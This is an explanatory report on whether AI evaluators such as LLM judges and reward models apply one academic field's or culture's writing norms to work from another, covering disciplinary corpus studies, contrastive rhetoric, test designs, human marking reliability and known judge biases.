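# Whether AI evaluators impose one field's writing norms on others

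## What is an AI evaluator, and how do writing norms differ between fields and cultures?

An AI evaluator is a language model, or a program built on one, that scores, ranks or comments on a piece of work. Researchers often call it an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. People now use AI evaluators on student essays, conference papers, published research and the answers of other AI systems, mostly because having experts read the work is slow and expensive.

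Writers in different communities have different ideas of what good writing is. "I think this argument fails" is normal in a philosophy journal but would sound odd from a mechanical engineer writing about a rival's bearing design. A community's writing norms are its shared expectations about structure, style, argument, evidence and citation. *Research Borderlands*, a 2025 study, sorts them into structural, stylistic, rhetorical and citational norms. An AI evaluator that has learned its norms from one community may misjudge work from another.

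### The forms an AI evaluator takes

In the simplest form of AI evaluation, someone gives a model a text and a set of criteria, and the model returns a single number or grade. Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Sheffield, has tried this with ChatGPT on journal articles in the social sciences, arts and humanities. He used papers and criteria from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research, last completed in 2021 with 34 subject panels. The Research on Research Institute's *Utility of LLMs in identifying and assessing academic genres*, which announces a talk by Thelwall, explains the motive. Expert review on this scale takes a lot of time, and hiring and promotion committees face the same task. A score alone is easy to collect, but it is hard to dispute because it comes without reasons.

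An evaluator can instead read two texts and pick the better one, which avoids the need to agree on what a score of seven out of ten means. Enough of these choices can be combined into a ranking. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, proposes research hypotheses and ranks them through a tournament of such comparisons. But when two texts are close in substance, a slight preference for one writing style can decide the result.

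An evaluator using a rubric judges a response against each criterion in a list and adds up the points. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how AI systems handle medical conversations, a language model checks each answer against criteria written by 262 physicians. The wording of a criterion can introduce writing norms. For example, "states the thesis in the first paragraph" reflects a convention in a way that "gives the correct dose" hardly does.

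A reward model is an AI evaluator trained on human choices between answers. Developers use its scores to train other models, including chatbots. People who read a chatbot's prose never see the scores that helped shape it.

AI evaluators also give written feedback. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI-written review, without a score, to the human reviews of submitted papers. Students ask chatbots for comments on their drafts. Unlike a grade, comments can lead a writer to revise the work before anyone else has read it.

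### How the disciplines write

Much of what linguists know about how writing differs between fields comes from Ken Hyland, an applied linguist who has spent decades counting features of academic prose. *Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005) brings together work based on 240 research articles, three from each of ten leading journals in each of eight disciplines, totaling 1.4 million words. Hyland searched them for about 320 words and phrases that writers use to show an attitude or address a reader, and checked that every hit was used that way. He also interviewed experienced researchers in the same fields.

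Four of his categories matter most here. Hedges signal less than full commitment to a claim (*might*, *perhaps*, *possible*). Boosters express certainty (*clearly*, *obviously*). Self-mention is the use of *I*, *we*, *my* and *our* for the author. Reader references are words such as *you* and the *we* that includes the reader. The table gives rates per 1,000 words. Its last column comes from a separate count by Hyland of ten papers per field, reproduced in Macmillan's teaching text *Differences across Disciplines*.

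| Field | Hedges | Boosters | Self-mention | Reader references | Questions | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 10.8 |
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 10.1 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 10.8 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Biology | 13.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.5 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
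| Electronic engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.3 |

The four humanities and social science fields have about 75 percent more features of this sort, across all those Hyland tracked, than the four science and engineering fields. Without philosophy, the gap shrinks to about 56 percent. Philosophers address the reader eleven times per 1,000 words, and writers in every other field do so at most 2.3 times.

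The split between the sciences and the humanities is only a rough guide to other writing norms too. Physicists write *I* and *we* as often as marketing scholars do. Biologists hedge nearly as much as sociologists and cite more than anyone else. So an evaluator with one setting for "science" and another for "humanities" would still apply the wrong norms to many papers.

Hyland, in *Disciplines and Discourses*, explains the differences between fields by what readers can take for granted. Laboratory scientists write for people who know the methods and often work on the same problem, so they can leave a lot unsaid. They also keep themselves out of the text, to suggest that anyone who did the experiment would get the same result. Philosophers and sociologists have fewer agreed tests to appeal to, so they have to argue in their own voice and leave room for a reader who disagrees.

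The interviews support this. A philosopher told Hyland that "the personal pronoun 'I' is very important in philosophy", because it marks where the author stands. A biologist thought papers were stronger without "we did this". The fields differ even more on the use of questions: a mechanical engineer found them "rather intrusive", an electronic engineer suspected that readers would find them condescending, and a philosopher said that questions were all there were in the field. These remarks are more useful for grading than the table. The table's frequencies record what journals printed, but they don't establish that a referee would mark a paper down for breaking the pattern. A researcher who calls a device irrelevant or condescending comes close to saying that a referee would.

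An invented example may help. Here is a claim about alarms as an engineering paper might put it:

> If two alarms share a power supply, losing that supply disables both. The second alarm therefore provides no protection against this failure.

And as a philosophy paper might:

> Two alarms that draw on the same power supply will both stop working if the supply fails, so the second seems to add no protection against that danger.

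The engineering version is 26 words long and the philosophical version 48. The engineering version has no hedge, no *I* and no question. It opens with an order to the reader, which is normal because directives such as *consider* are the one device in Hyland's list that is more common in science and engineering. In print it would probably also carry a numbered citation. The philosophical version hedges twice, boosts once, asks a question and includes the reader with *us* and *we*. An engineer might call the philosophical version padded, and a philosopher might complain that the engineering version never mentions the view under attack.

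That complaint has some force, because a field's writing conventions can be only partly separated from its content. In philosophical prose, for example, naming the opposing view is both a convention and part of the argument. No study in this area entirely avoids this problem.

Writing norms also change over time. In *Points of Reference*, Hyland and Jiang (2017) compared 360 articles from 1965, 1985 and 2015, drawn from the same journals in applied linguistics, sociology, electrical engineering and biology. Citations doubled, from 68 to 138 per 10,000 words. The rate rose by more than 270 percent in applied linguistics, 235 percent in electrical engineering and 160 percent in sociology, but by much less in biology, where authors already cited heavily in 1965. Using the same corpus, Hyland (2023) found in *Changing Times; Changing Texts* that the fields were growing more alike. Hedges fell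 by 36 percent in applied linguistics and 21 percent in sociology, but rose by 14 percent in biology and 8 percent in electrical engineering. Self-mention rose by 163 percent in biology. In *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, Yang and Guo studied education, history, mechanical engineering and physics, and found that hedging and boosting together declined significantly between 1960 and 2020.

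Hyland's table therefore describes journals from about two decades ago and is too old to use as a style guide now. An evaluator's information about a field could as easily be outdated as wrong from the start.

Since 1966, Cornell University has held that each field decides what counts as good writing in that field. Most American universities send first-year students to one general composition course. Cornell rejected that model, and its professors teach writing within their own subjects, in seminars of 17. After the university assessed the programme in 2002–2004, Monroe (2007) argued in *Writing, Assessment, and the Authority of the Disciplines* that the authority to judge writing belongs to each discipline. He would treat "with the utmost skepticism" any outside assessors who had only a general expertise in writing.

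An AI evaluator is about as general as an outside assessor can be, so if Monroe is right, the worry is serious. But Monroe, who writes from inside the Cornell programme, argues from how universities divide authority. That is a separate question from whether a general assessor actually gets the marks wrong, which researchers can measure.

### Contrastive rhetoric

Also in 1966, Robert Kaplan published *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education*, the essay that began contrastive rhetoric, the study of how writing conventions vary with language and culture. Kaplan wanted to explain why teachers kept commenting that foreign students' papers had all the material but were somehow "out of focus". He argued that these students had mastered English sentences but not the order of thought that English-speaking readers expect. An English paragraph normally starts with a topic statement and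 develops it in a straight line, or else gives examples and draws them together at the end.

Kaplan examined 598 compositions by foreign students and described other patterns. Arabic speakers built paragraphs out of parallel clauses joined by *and* and *but*. Some Asian writers circled a subject without addressing it directly. Writers of French and Spanish digressed more. Kaplan summarized these patterns in five small diagrams, with a straight line for English and a spiral for what he called "Oriental" writing. The diagrams are probably the best-known part of the essay.

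The evidence for Kaplan's diagrams is thin. Speakers of East and Southeast Asian languages wrote 381 of the compositions, and Japanese speakers wrote 135 of those, more than any other group. Yet Kaplan defines "Oriental" in a footnote as Chinese and Korean "but not Japanese". His only sample of the spiral, the diagram for "Oriental" writing, is by a Korean student whose English, he admits, was weaker than that of the others he quotes. He excluded the only Russian composition because the group was too small, then based the Russian diagram on a single translated paragraph about Khrushchev's fall. He compares learners' class exercises with a passage by the Victorian historian Macaulay, his model of English. Nearly all the student writing was in English, so it could not show how people write in Arabic or Korean.

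Kaplan qualified his claims, saying that the English order was neither better nor worse than any other, that his categories overlapped, and that a real system would need "much more detailed and more accurate descriptions". His practical aim was to give students a form that American universities would accept.

In 1987 John Hinds, a linguist who worked on Japanese, asked whether the writer or the reader is responsible for making a text clear. He argued that writers in English must state the point, mark the transitions and leave little for readers to work out, while in Japanese more of the responsibility falls to the reader. In *The Reader-Writer Responsibility Scale as a Basis for Practice*, Magennis (1996) stresses that Hinds described a tendency, not an "inviolate rule", and cites Hinds's evidence that Japanese readers "savor" some mystification.

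*Kishoutenketsu and the 5-Paragraph Essay* describes a form called *kishōtenketsu*, in which the writer introduces a topic, develops it, brings in a twist, and then concludes. The thesis comes in the twist, so a marker who looked for it in the opening paragraph wouldn't find it and might well conclude that the essay lacked one.

Magennis, who taught English in Spain, applied the scale to his own students and collected criticisms that English and Spanish readers make of each other's prose. English readers find Spanish expository prose rambling and pompous. Spanish scientists in an earlier study complained that "Americans and British write for bobos" (fools). One reader finds a text clear where another finds it childish, or complex where another finds it incoherent. A rubric that awards points for "clarity" therefore favors one group's norms, perhaps without its author noticing.

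*The Transfer of L1 Rhetoric in L2 Texts* (L1 and L2 stand for first and second language) describes an experiment on whether such expectations change how people rate a text, with 28 native readers of English and a control group of ten Japanese readers. The English readers found texts with a typically Japanese organisation significantly harder to follow and rated them lower. The writer's level of English did not necessarily determine the ratings.

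So far this fits Hinds. However, the English organisation also helped the Japanese readers, which counts against the view that each culture simply prefers its own. They may have expected English order because they were reading English, but ten readers are too few to settle the question.

### The charge of stereotyping

One objection to this tradition is that it treats people as samples of a culture. A Korean student may have learned to write from American textbooks, and a Japanese physicist from physics journals. Expecting either to write in a spiral because of their first language is a stereotype, and an unflattering one, since the diagrams show English as a straight line and other languages as departures from it. In 2004, Ryuko Kubota and Al Lehner called for a "critical contrastive rhetoric" that would not treat cultures as fixed and uniform. They wanted researchers to study the variety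 within a culture and the power that makes English the standard for judging other languages.

Few people have tested Hinds's version, which is a further weakness. In *Reader Versus Writer Responsibility Revisited*, Salski and Dolgikh (2018) note how little research had examined what exactly makes a language or a text reader- or writer-responsible. Meanwhile the idea spread through business training and teaching guides as though it were settled. A 2014 Language Log post, *Is English a "writer-responsible language" and Chinese, Korean, and Japanese "reader-responsible languages"?*, leaned towards calling it a trait of cultures rather than of languages, since anyone can write clearly or vaguely in any language. One commenter pointed out that seventeenth-century writers of English also thought an important subject demanded elaborate prose. If English could change that much, the label describes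 a period and a kind of schooling at least as much as a language.

The field's main answer came from the applied linguist Ulla Connor. In *Contrastive Rhetoric* (1996), she extended the subject beyond student essays to research articles, grant proposals and business writing, and examined who was writing for whom and in what situation. She later argued that the critics were attacking Kaplan's first essay as if the field had not changed since. She proposed a new name, intercultural rhetoric, for work that still analyses texts but also studies the people who write them and the settings they write in.

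This reply is reasonable, though it concedes a lot. If genre, schooling and audience all matter, a writer's nationality predicts rather little about a particular essay. EdTech Books' *reader responsible vs writer responsible*, a text for trainee teachers, likewise says that the patterns are descriptive and do not predict what a given student will do.

There is better support for the weaker claim that people learn at school what an essay should look like and bring that to whatever they write and read afterwards. At George Mason University in Virginia, many of the international students interviewed for Written Accents' *Reader-Writer Responsible* could not see why American teachers cared so much about an explicit thesis and topic sentences. An AI evaluator can therefore misjudge an essay because the student was taught to save the main point for late in the essay, whether or not there is such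 a thing as "Japanese thought".

### The question

The question is whether AI evaluators commit what can be called norm imposition, which means scoring work by another community's writing norms and so giving it a different score than its own experts would give the same content. An evaluator can also misjudge a philosophy paper because it is bad at philosophy, or because it gives higher scores to long, polished prose in every field, but neither error comes from applying another field's norms. To find norm imposition, researchers have to show that the error changes with the conventions a text follows when its content is held constant.

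## What would count as imposing a norm, and do human evaluators do it too?

Suppose an AI evaluator gives a philosophy paper 58 out of 100, and the philosophers who read it agree on 68. The evaluator might have scored the paper ten points lower because it imposed another field's norms, but three other errors could produce the same gap.

### Four errors that can look alike

The evaluator may just be harsh. If it takes ten points off every paper in every field, it makes a severity error, and adding ten points to every score corrects it.

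It may instead have missed the point of this particular paper. An evaluator that underrates some papers and overrates others puts them in the wrong order, and adding a constant to every score won't fix that.

The paper could also have lost points for its style. An evaluator's style weight for a feature is how much its score moves when that feature changes and the content doesn't. Some style weights, such as a preference for length, are wrong in every field, while others suit one field and are wrong in another. Taking off ten points for *I* and for questions would suit the mechanical engineer who told Hyland that questions were intrusive, but it would be a mistake in philosophy. Only applying a style weight outside the field it suits counts as norm imposition.

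Imposing a norm can easily look like severity. If nearly all philosophers write *I* and ask questions, an evaluator that penalizes both will lower the scores of nearly all their papers by about the same amount. The order of the papers hardly changes, so the evaluator's scores still correlate well with the scores philosophers give. Someone who noticed the low average might add ten points to every philosophy paper. The average would be right, but the rare philosopher who writes like an engineer would get ten points too many.

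### The matched-rewrite test

The strongest test starts with matched rewrites, which are two versions of one piece with the same content, one in the conventions of field A and one in those of field B. The AI evaluator scores both versions, and so do experts from the field the piece belongs to. The researcher repeats this for pieces from both fields and calculates, for each field:

> gap = (AI's score for the A-style version − AI's score for the B-style version) − (experts' score for the A-style version − experts' score for the B-style version)

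All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Field of the work | Scored by | A-style version | B-style version | Preference for A style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experts | 72 | 63 | +9 |
| A | AI | 69 | 60 | +9 |
| B | Experts | 62 | 70 | −8 |
| B | AI | 71 | 64 | +7 |

In field A, the AI is three points harsher than the experts, but that cancels out in the subtraction. Both prefer the A style by nine points, so the gap is 0. In field B, the experts prefer their own style by eight points, while the AI prefers the A style by seven. The size of the imposition is the gap between them, 7 − (−8) = 15 points.

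Comparing average scores would not reveal the imposed norm. In field B, the AI scores the version that follows the field's conventions six points lower than the experts do, and the version that copies field A nine points higher. These differences mostly cancel out, so the AI's average across the two versions is 67.5 and the experts' is 66.

The test needs both fields. If the AI had preferred the A style by 24 points in field A, the gap would have been 15 points there too. It would then be likelier that the AI weights style wrongly in every field, for example because it favors longer text and the A-style versions happened to be longer.

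Making the pairs is the hard part, because conventions and content overlap, as they did in the alarm example. Before anyone scores the two versions, experts should compare them and reject any pair in which one version has a claim or evidence that the other lacks. The rewriting should go in both directions, because a rewrite may be clumsier than the original, and a lower score for clumsiness would look like a preference for the original's style. Different experts should score each version, because an expert who has read one will recognize the other.

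If the AI picks the better of the two versions instead of scoring each, it should see them in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 AI judges, describes two judges in commercial use that gave highly repeatable results (test–retest reliability above 0.95) but strongly favoured answers based on their position. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not have exposed this bias.

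It would also help to have experts from field A score the field B pairs. If they also preferred the A style by seven points, the AI would be doing no worse than human experts from another field.

### When it is fair to apply an outside norm

A course in English academic writing exists partly to teach students to state a thesis early. A student who saves the thesis for the end has not done what the course asked, even if teachers in the student's home country would have admired the essay. The right expert baseline is therefore the judgment of the course's teachers, and an AI grader that agrees with them is not imposing a norm. Similarly, an engineer applying to a fund whose reviewers come from every field has to write for those reviewers, so their judgment is the right baseline for the application.

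The argument that clarity serves every reader is harder to assess. It has some support, since the Japanese readers in the small experiment described earlier also found English organization easier to follow. The argument can be checked case by case with the matched-rewrite test. If field B's experts also score the plainer version higher, the two fields share a norm of plainness and rewarding it is fair. The Spanish scientists who thought English prose was for fools would presumably not have scored the plainer version higher.

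Experts can be wrong about their own field's prose, though. A field may have got used to writing that its newcomers struggle to understand, and an AI that preferred plainer writing would then fail the test even though it was right about what helps those readers. A researcher could check this by giving each version to different newcomers and asking them questions about the content. If those who read the plainer version understood more, the AI's preference would be good advice for the field, but still a poor reason to mark down a student who wrote the way the field's teachers had taught.

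### What weaker designs can show

Matched rewrites are expensive, so most researchers work with texts and scores that already exist.

One option is to correlate the AI's scores with features of the writing, as researchers have done with AI scores for REF abstracts. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that AI graders gave higher scores than human graders to short or underdeveloped essays. But short essays usually contain less, so the AI graders could be giving too little weight to length, to substance, or to both. Correlations like this can identify features worth testing, but showing that a feature itself affects the score requires changing that feature and leaving the rest of the text alone.

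Another option is to compare how well the AI agrees with experts in different fields. The difficulty is that human markers also agree with each other less in some fields than in others. Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on marking cites correlations between markers of usually 0.9 or above in university physics, and an average of 0.44 in a 1936 study of history honours papers. In classical test theory, the square root of the correlation between markers is the highest correlation that even a perfect evaluator could be expected to have with a single marker, which is about 0.95 in physics and 0.66 in history. So if the AI correlated with experts at 0.8 in physics and 0.5 in history, most of its apparent failure in history could come from the human marks.

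Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological measurement, have a third approach. They treat each marker as a measuring instrument with its own faults. Their standard tool, many-facet Rasch measurement, explains every score by several "facets" at once:

> log-odds of a score of *k* rather than *k* − 1 = quality of the essay − severity of the marker − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of step *k*

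A computer estimates all of these together from a large table of scores, so it can identify a severe marker even if that marker happened to get the weaker essays. Researchers can also add a term for combinations, such as a particular marker scoring a particular criterion. *Judging the Judges*, presented at a conference in April 2026, used such a model on English essays and found that an AI matched a human expert's overall severity but was more lenient about the development of ideas and harsher about language conventions.

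*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared scores from five open-weight models with human scores on three sets of essays, and also found that the models scored grammar and conventions harshly. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). The best model reached 0.60 when it gave a single overall score, but only 0.32 on a rubric with six traits.

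This is evidence of misplaced style weights, but it doesn't show whether those weights are wrong everywhere or only in some communities. Adding a term for combinations of marker and field would help, because it could show that an AI is unusually hard on philosophy, though not whether the cause was the philosophers' conventions or their arguments. The Rasch model also estimates an essay's quality from the scores themselves, so a prejudice that every marker shares becomes part of the estimate. Comparing AI markers only with one another would therefore hide any norm they had all learned.

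### An audit of twelve AI graders

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used these methods on twelve models from four providers. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The models scored 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection of school writing in which two trained people had marked every essay.

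The models differed widely in severity. On the ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve models correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a grader by correlation would have revealed little difference between them. On the English essays, the two human markers' average scores differed by about 1 percent of the range, while the spread among the models was 15 to 33 percent, depending on the essay set. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with just two people exaggerates the contrast, but Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human markers.

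Severity this large can decide who passes. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56 percent of all the essays despite their passing human scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to correct the model's average. Wrong fails dropped to 10 percent, but 16 percent of essays now passed when they should have failed. Across the models, the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160, so most of the disagreement didn't come from a constant offset. Some of the rest must be noise in the human scores.

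How harshly a model grades isn't fixed either. It shifted with all five version changes that Sunkavalli examined, and moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average ENEM score by 133 points. The models' order from harshest to most lenient also changed substantially when Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric, though it remained stable under a rewording in Portuguese.

Severity can also depend on how good the essay is. The models scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this is a statistical illusion, because essays with very high human scores include many that the humans overrated. A check that allows for this, on the English essays, confirmed the pattern in two of the four sets, found no pattern in a third, and found the reverse in a set of long narratives. Where the pattern is real, it could be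 mistaken for norm imposition. If the best papers in a sample mostly came from one field, an evaluator that pulled scores towards the middle would seem biased against that field.

Sunkavalli also looked for halo, the tendency of a general impression to affect scores that should be separate. Halo matters for writing norms because an evaluator that dislikes a paper's style may also lower its score for argument, even if the rubric scores style separately. The pre-registered comparison, which set models' scores on Portuguese essays against trained human markers' scores on English ones, suggested that the models had more halo, by a margin that barely met the criterion. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same English essays, the result reversed, and no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human markers. Sunkavalli regards the question as open. Asking for each score in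 a separate request cut halo by about half, so it is a simple precaution in the meantime.

The audit provides strong evidence of severity error but little evidence about norm imposition. Even after allowing for their general severity, models disagreed about particular essays, and this disagreement accounted for 14 percent of the total variation in scores. Some of it could come from models weighting style differently, but no essay had a matched rewrite, so there is no way to tell how much.

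### How well human markers agree

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compares AI marks with two well-known results for human markers. The first, from Dracup (1997), is a range of correlations from 0.47 to 0.93 in psychology degrees. The second, from Laming (1990), is a range from 0.47 to 0.72 when pairs of university examiners marked the same answers blind. Both results are more complicated as Meadows and Billington report them.

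Laming's range covers only the better of two years. In the other, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, and Laming concluded that the marks were too imprecise to support the degree classes students received. Dracup's range is for compulsory units. On some optional units with few students, the two markers' scores were not significantly correlated. But when Dracup averaged each student's marks over all units, the correlation between first and second markers was 0.93, and he judged the degree classes reliable enough. An AI evaluator that correlated with a human marker at 0.45 would look poor compared with the human markers in Laming's better year, but excellent compared with those in the other year.

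Human markers can also disagree widely about a single essay. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) describes a 1994 study by Newstead and Dennis in which 14 experienced psychology examiners marked the same six scripts. One examiner gave an essay 85, an excellent first, and another gave it 50, on the border between a second and a third. In a 1969 study for Britain's National Union of Students, five markers scored 50 essays on a 100-point scale, and the marks for an essay differed by 19 points on average. These findings are compatible with the 1 percent difference in Sunkavalli's English essays, which is between two markers' averages over hundreds of essays, because individual disagreements mostly cancel in an average.

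The expert baseline in a matched-rewrite test therefore needs many scores. If different experts score the two versions, and two experts' scores for the same text typically differ by about 20 points, a 15-point gap on one pair could easily come from the difference between experts. Over 100 pairs, the uncertainty in the average gap shrinks to about 2 points, so a 15-point gap would be clear.

Disagreement between markers from the same field is mostly not norm imposition, because they share the field's norms. It may even be useful. Stephen Wiseman, who had teams of four mark eleven-year-olds' compositions in the 1940s, wanted markers who were each consistent but differed from one another, so that each composition was "illuminated by beams from different angles". Adding their marks together balanced out individual tastes, which only works when the tastes differ. Four engineers marking a philosophy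 paper would probably share an aversion to rhetorical questions, so averaging their marks would not remove it. Running one AI evaluator four times has the same weakness.

### Funding panels

Evidence on whether people impose their own field's norms comes from Michèle Lamont, a Harvard sociologist whose book *How Professors Think* (2009) studies American panels that award fellowships across the social sciences and humanities. A related article, *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009), draws on 81 interviews about twelve panels. The panelists had different ideas of good research. More than half of the social scientists valued proposals that tested hypotheses and aimed at general findings, while none of the humanists explained their judgments that way.

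Even so, almost all of them thought their panel had been fair. They described judging each proposal by the standards of its own discipline, a rule that Mallard and colleagues call "cognitive contextualization". One anthropologist rated a political scientist's proposal highly although it included less fieldwork than she would have expected from an anthropologist. Panelists also deferred to colleagues who knew the field. One political scientist, who found historians' love of the particular hard to judge, said "I tend to shut up on the history ones". *Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) lists respect for disciplinary sovereignty and deference to expertise among the rules that panelists must follow for others to accept the result as fair.

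The rule broke down openly three times. In one case, a political theorist defended a philosophy proposal against an anthropologist, a historian and a literature scholar, who found it too universal and wanted more detail. The panel had to vote, which was very unusual, and the theorist came away thinking the decision was wrong. In another, a political scientist called a proposal "ideological and not objective", while other panelists counted political commitment in its favor. The panel rejected it after two more people read it.

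The remaining dispute was over a geographer's statement that she would "measure" a change. An economist took this as a promise of numbers and objected that the proposal had no method for producing them. A historian took it to mean a qualitative assessment. When accused of forcing one discipline's standards on another, the economist replied, "I'm holding her to her own standards". That was probably sincere, but the economist had read the word as economists use it and judged the proposal against that reading. This shows how someone can impose a norm while trying not to. The geographer got the funding, but the historian believed this was only because he had "thrown a fit".

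The count of three disputes in twelve panels is probably too low, because a dispute becomes visible only when a panelist recognizes the mistake and objects. The evidence is also mostly self-reported, since the researchers observed only three panels. Of the 49 panelists, 31 used just one set of standards to explain their judgments. Mallard and colleagues attribute this partly to restraint, as people kept quiet about work they felt unqualified to judge, but people who applied their own standards to everything would also show this pattern. Lamont (2009) was less reassuring than the interviews. In a blog post about her book, she wrote that what panelists find "fascinating" is often what resembles their own work. HuffPost's *A Fairness Doctrine For Academia* describes panelists as aiming for consistent standards across disciplines while respecting the differences between them, two goals that can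 easily conflict.

Human evaluators do impose norms, but nobody knows how often, because these panels never scored matched rewrites. Panel members could decline to judge what they didn't understand, and a colleague from the field could object. An AI evaluator working alone usually scores every proposal, and has neither safeguard unless someone adds it.

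## Why would an evaluator carry one field's norms into another?

The economist who objected to the geographer's "measure" had learned the word from other economists. A language model has no such home discipline, because its training text includes journals from fields as different as philosophy and engineering. It can also easily tell these fields apart, so it isn't obvious why it would hold one to another's norms.

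Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right. Most of the evidence comes from chatbot answers, news summaries and creative writing, so applying it to academic fields means assuming that it holds there too.

### Pooled preference data

The standard reward model, trained on people's choices between two texts, gives every text a score, its reward *r*, and converts the difference between two rewards into a probability:

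> probability that a reader prefers text x to text y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit people's choices, but the formula has no term for who made each choice.

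That omission can produce norm imposition by arithmetic alone. Take a stylistic feature, such as putting the conclusion first. Suppose it adds one point to a text's reward for readers in field A and takes one point off for readers in field B. When two texts differ only in this feature, A's readers choose the text that has it 73 percent of the time, and B's readers 27 percent. Now pool the pairs, with 80 percent of them from field A. The share of all pairs in which the feature wins is:

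> 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639

A model that ignores the field can learn only one weight for the feature. The best-fitting weight is ln(0.639 / 0.361), or about +0.57, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.639. The model therefore predicts that readers in either field will choose the feature 64 percent of the time. Readers in field B choose it 27 percent of the time, so the prediction is off by 37 points there, compared with nine points in field A.

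A developer could easily miss this. A model that always picks the text with the feature matches the human choice in 64 percent of the pooled pairs, while one that took the field into account would reach 73 percent. If field B supplied only 5 percent of the pairs, the two figures would be 71 and 73 percent. Learning a field's preferences improves overall accuracy less when the field supplies fewer of the pairs.

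A model that can recognize the field doesn't have to make this error. Reward models are usually language models, and a paper's vocabulary identifies its field, so a model could learn +1 for engineering and −1 for philosophy. It wouldn't need much data. If this were the only feature to learn, a hundred pairs from field B would be enough to estimate its weight to within about half a point.

Even an evaluator that recognizes the field can apply the wrong norms if the people who judged its training pairs didn't share that field's norms. Suppose a company hires the same raters for every subject, and they prefer the conclusion first even in philosophy. The model will learn their taste accurately and apply it to philosophers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this kind of problem hidden context, meaning something that influenced the annotators' choices but never reached the reward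 model. It proposes learning a range of possible rewards for each text instead of a single number, so that a wide range indicates disagreement the data can't explain. That would work if some of the raters were philosophers, but otherwise there would be no disagreement to detect.

The example also assumes that groups of readers want opposite things, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three collections of human choices between chatbot answers and found that most traits mattered about equally in all of them. One exception was politeness, which two of the collections favored but the third, from a general chatbot arena, did not appear to favor. But these were choices between chatbot answers, and nobody sorted the voters by discipline.

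The collections differed more in which traits came up. Bold and italic text was relevant to 60 percent of the arena data but only 2 percent of PRISM, a collection about value-laden topics. The model learns about a feature from a pair only if the two texts differ in it. So a field could supply 20 percent of the pairs but have much less than 20 percent of the influence on what the model learns about a particular feature.

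In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators actually express. Across seven datasets, they found that a few interpretable features accounted for most of the preference signal. If so, one wrong weight could badly distort an evaluator's judgments. Researchers could also use their method to test the pooling explanation directly, by collecting choices from philosophers and engineers separately and checking whether any of the weights changed sign.

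The mechanism works in theory, and hiring general raters to judge specialist texts would be enough to trigger it. But no one has shown that a real reward model has learned a majority field's weights and applied them to a minority field.

### Familiar text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts a text of *N* tokens:

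> perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token, given everything before it))

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. If evaluators give higher scores to text with low perplexity, which is text they can predict well, they will tend to favor the conventions most common in their training data.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that GPT-4 gave higher ratings to more predictable text, which they call familiarity bias. They compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with ratings by human experts, and used a related model to calculate perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, and those it rated 5 averaged 5.34. For the experts'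 ratings, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36, a much smaller difference. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable *articles*, although it was supposed to be rating the summaries. The experts' coherence ratings showed no such trend.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used familiarity to explain why models favor their own answers. They asked eight models to judge pairs of chatbot replies that people had already voted on. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other one.

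Wataoka and colleagues then looked at perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, in six open models. Four of the six responded to it more strongly than people did, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The four treated their own text and other models' text about the same once perplexity was equal. On this account, a model overrates its own writing because that writing is predictable to it, and it would also overrate similar writing by anyone else. The account's weakness is that it could not be tested on GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference, because the researchers could not calculate its perplexity.

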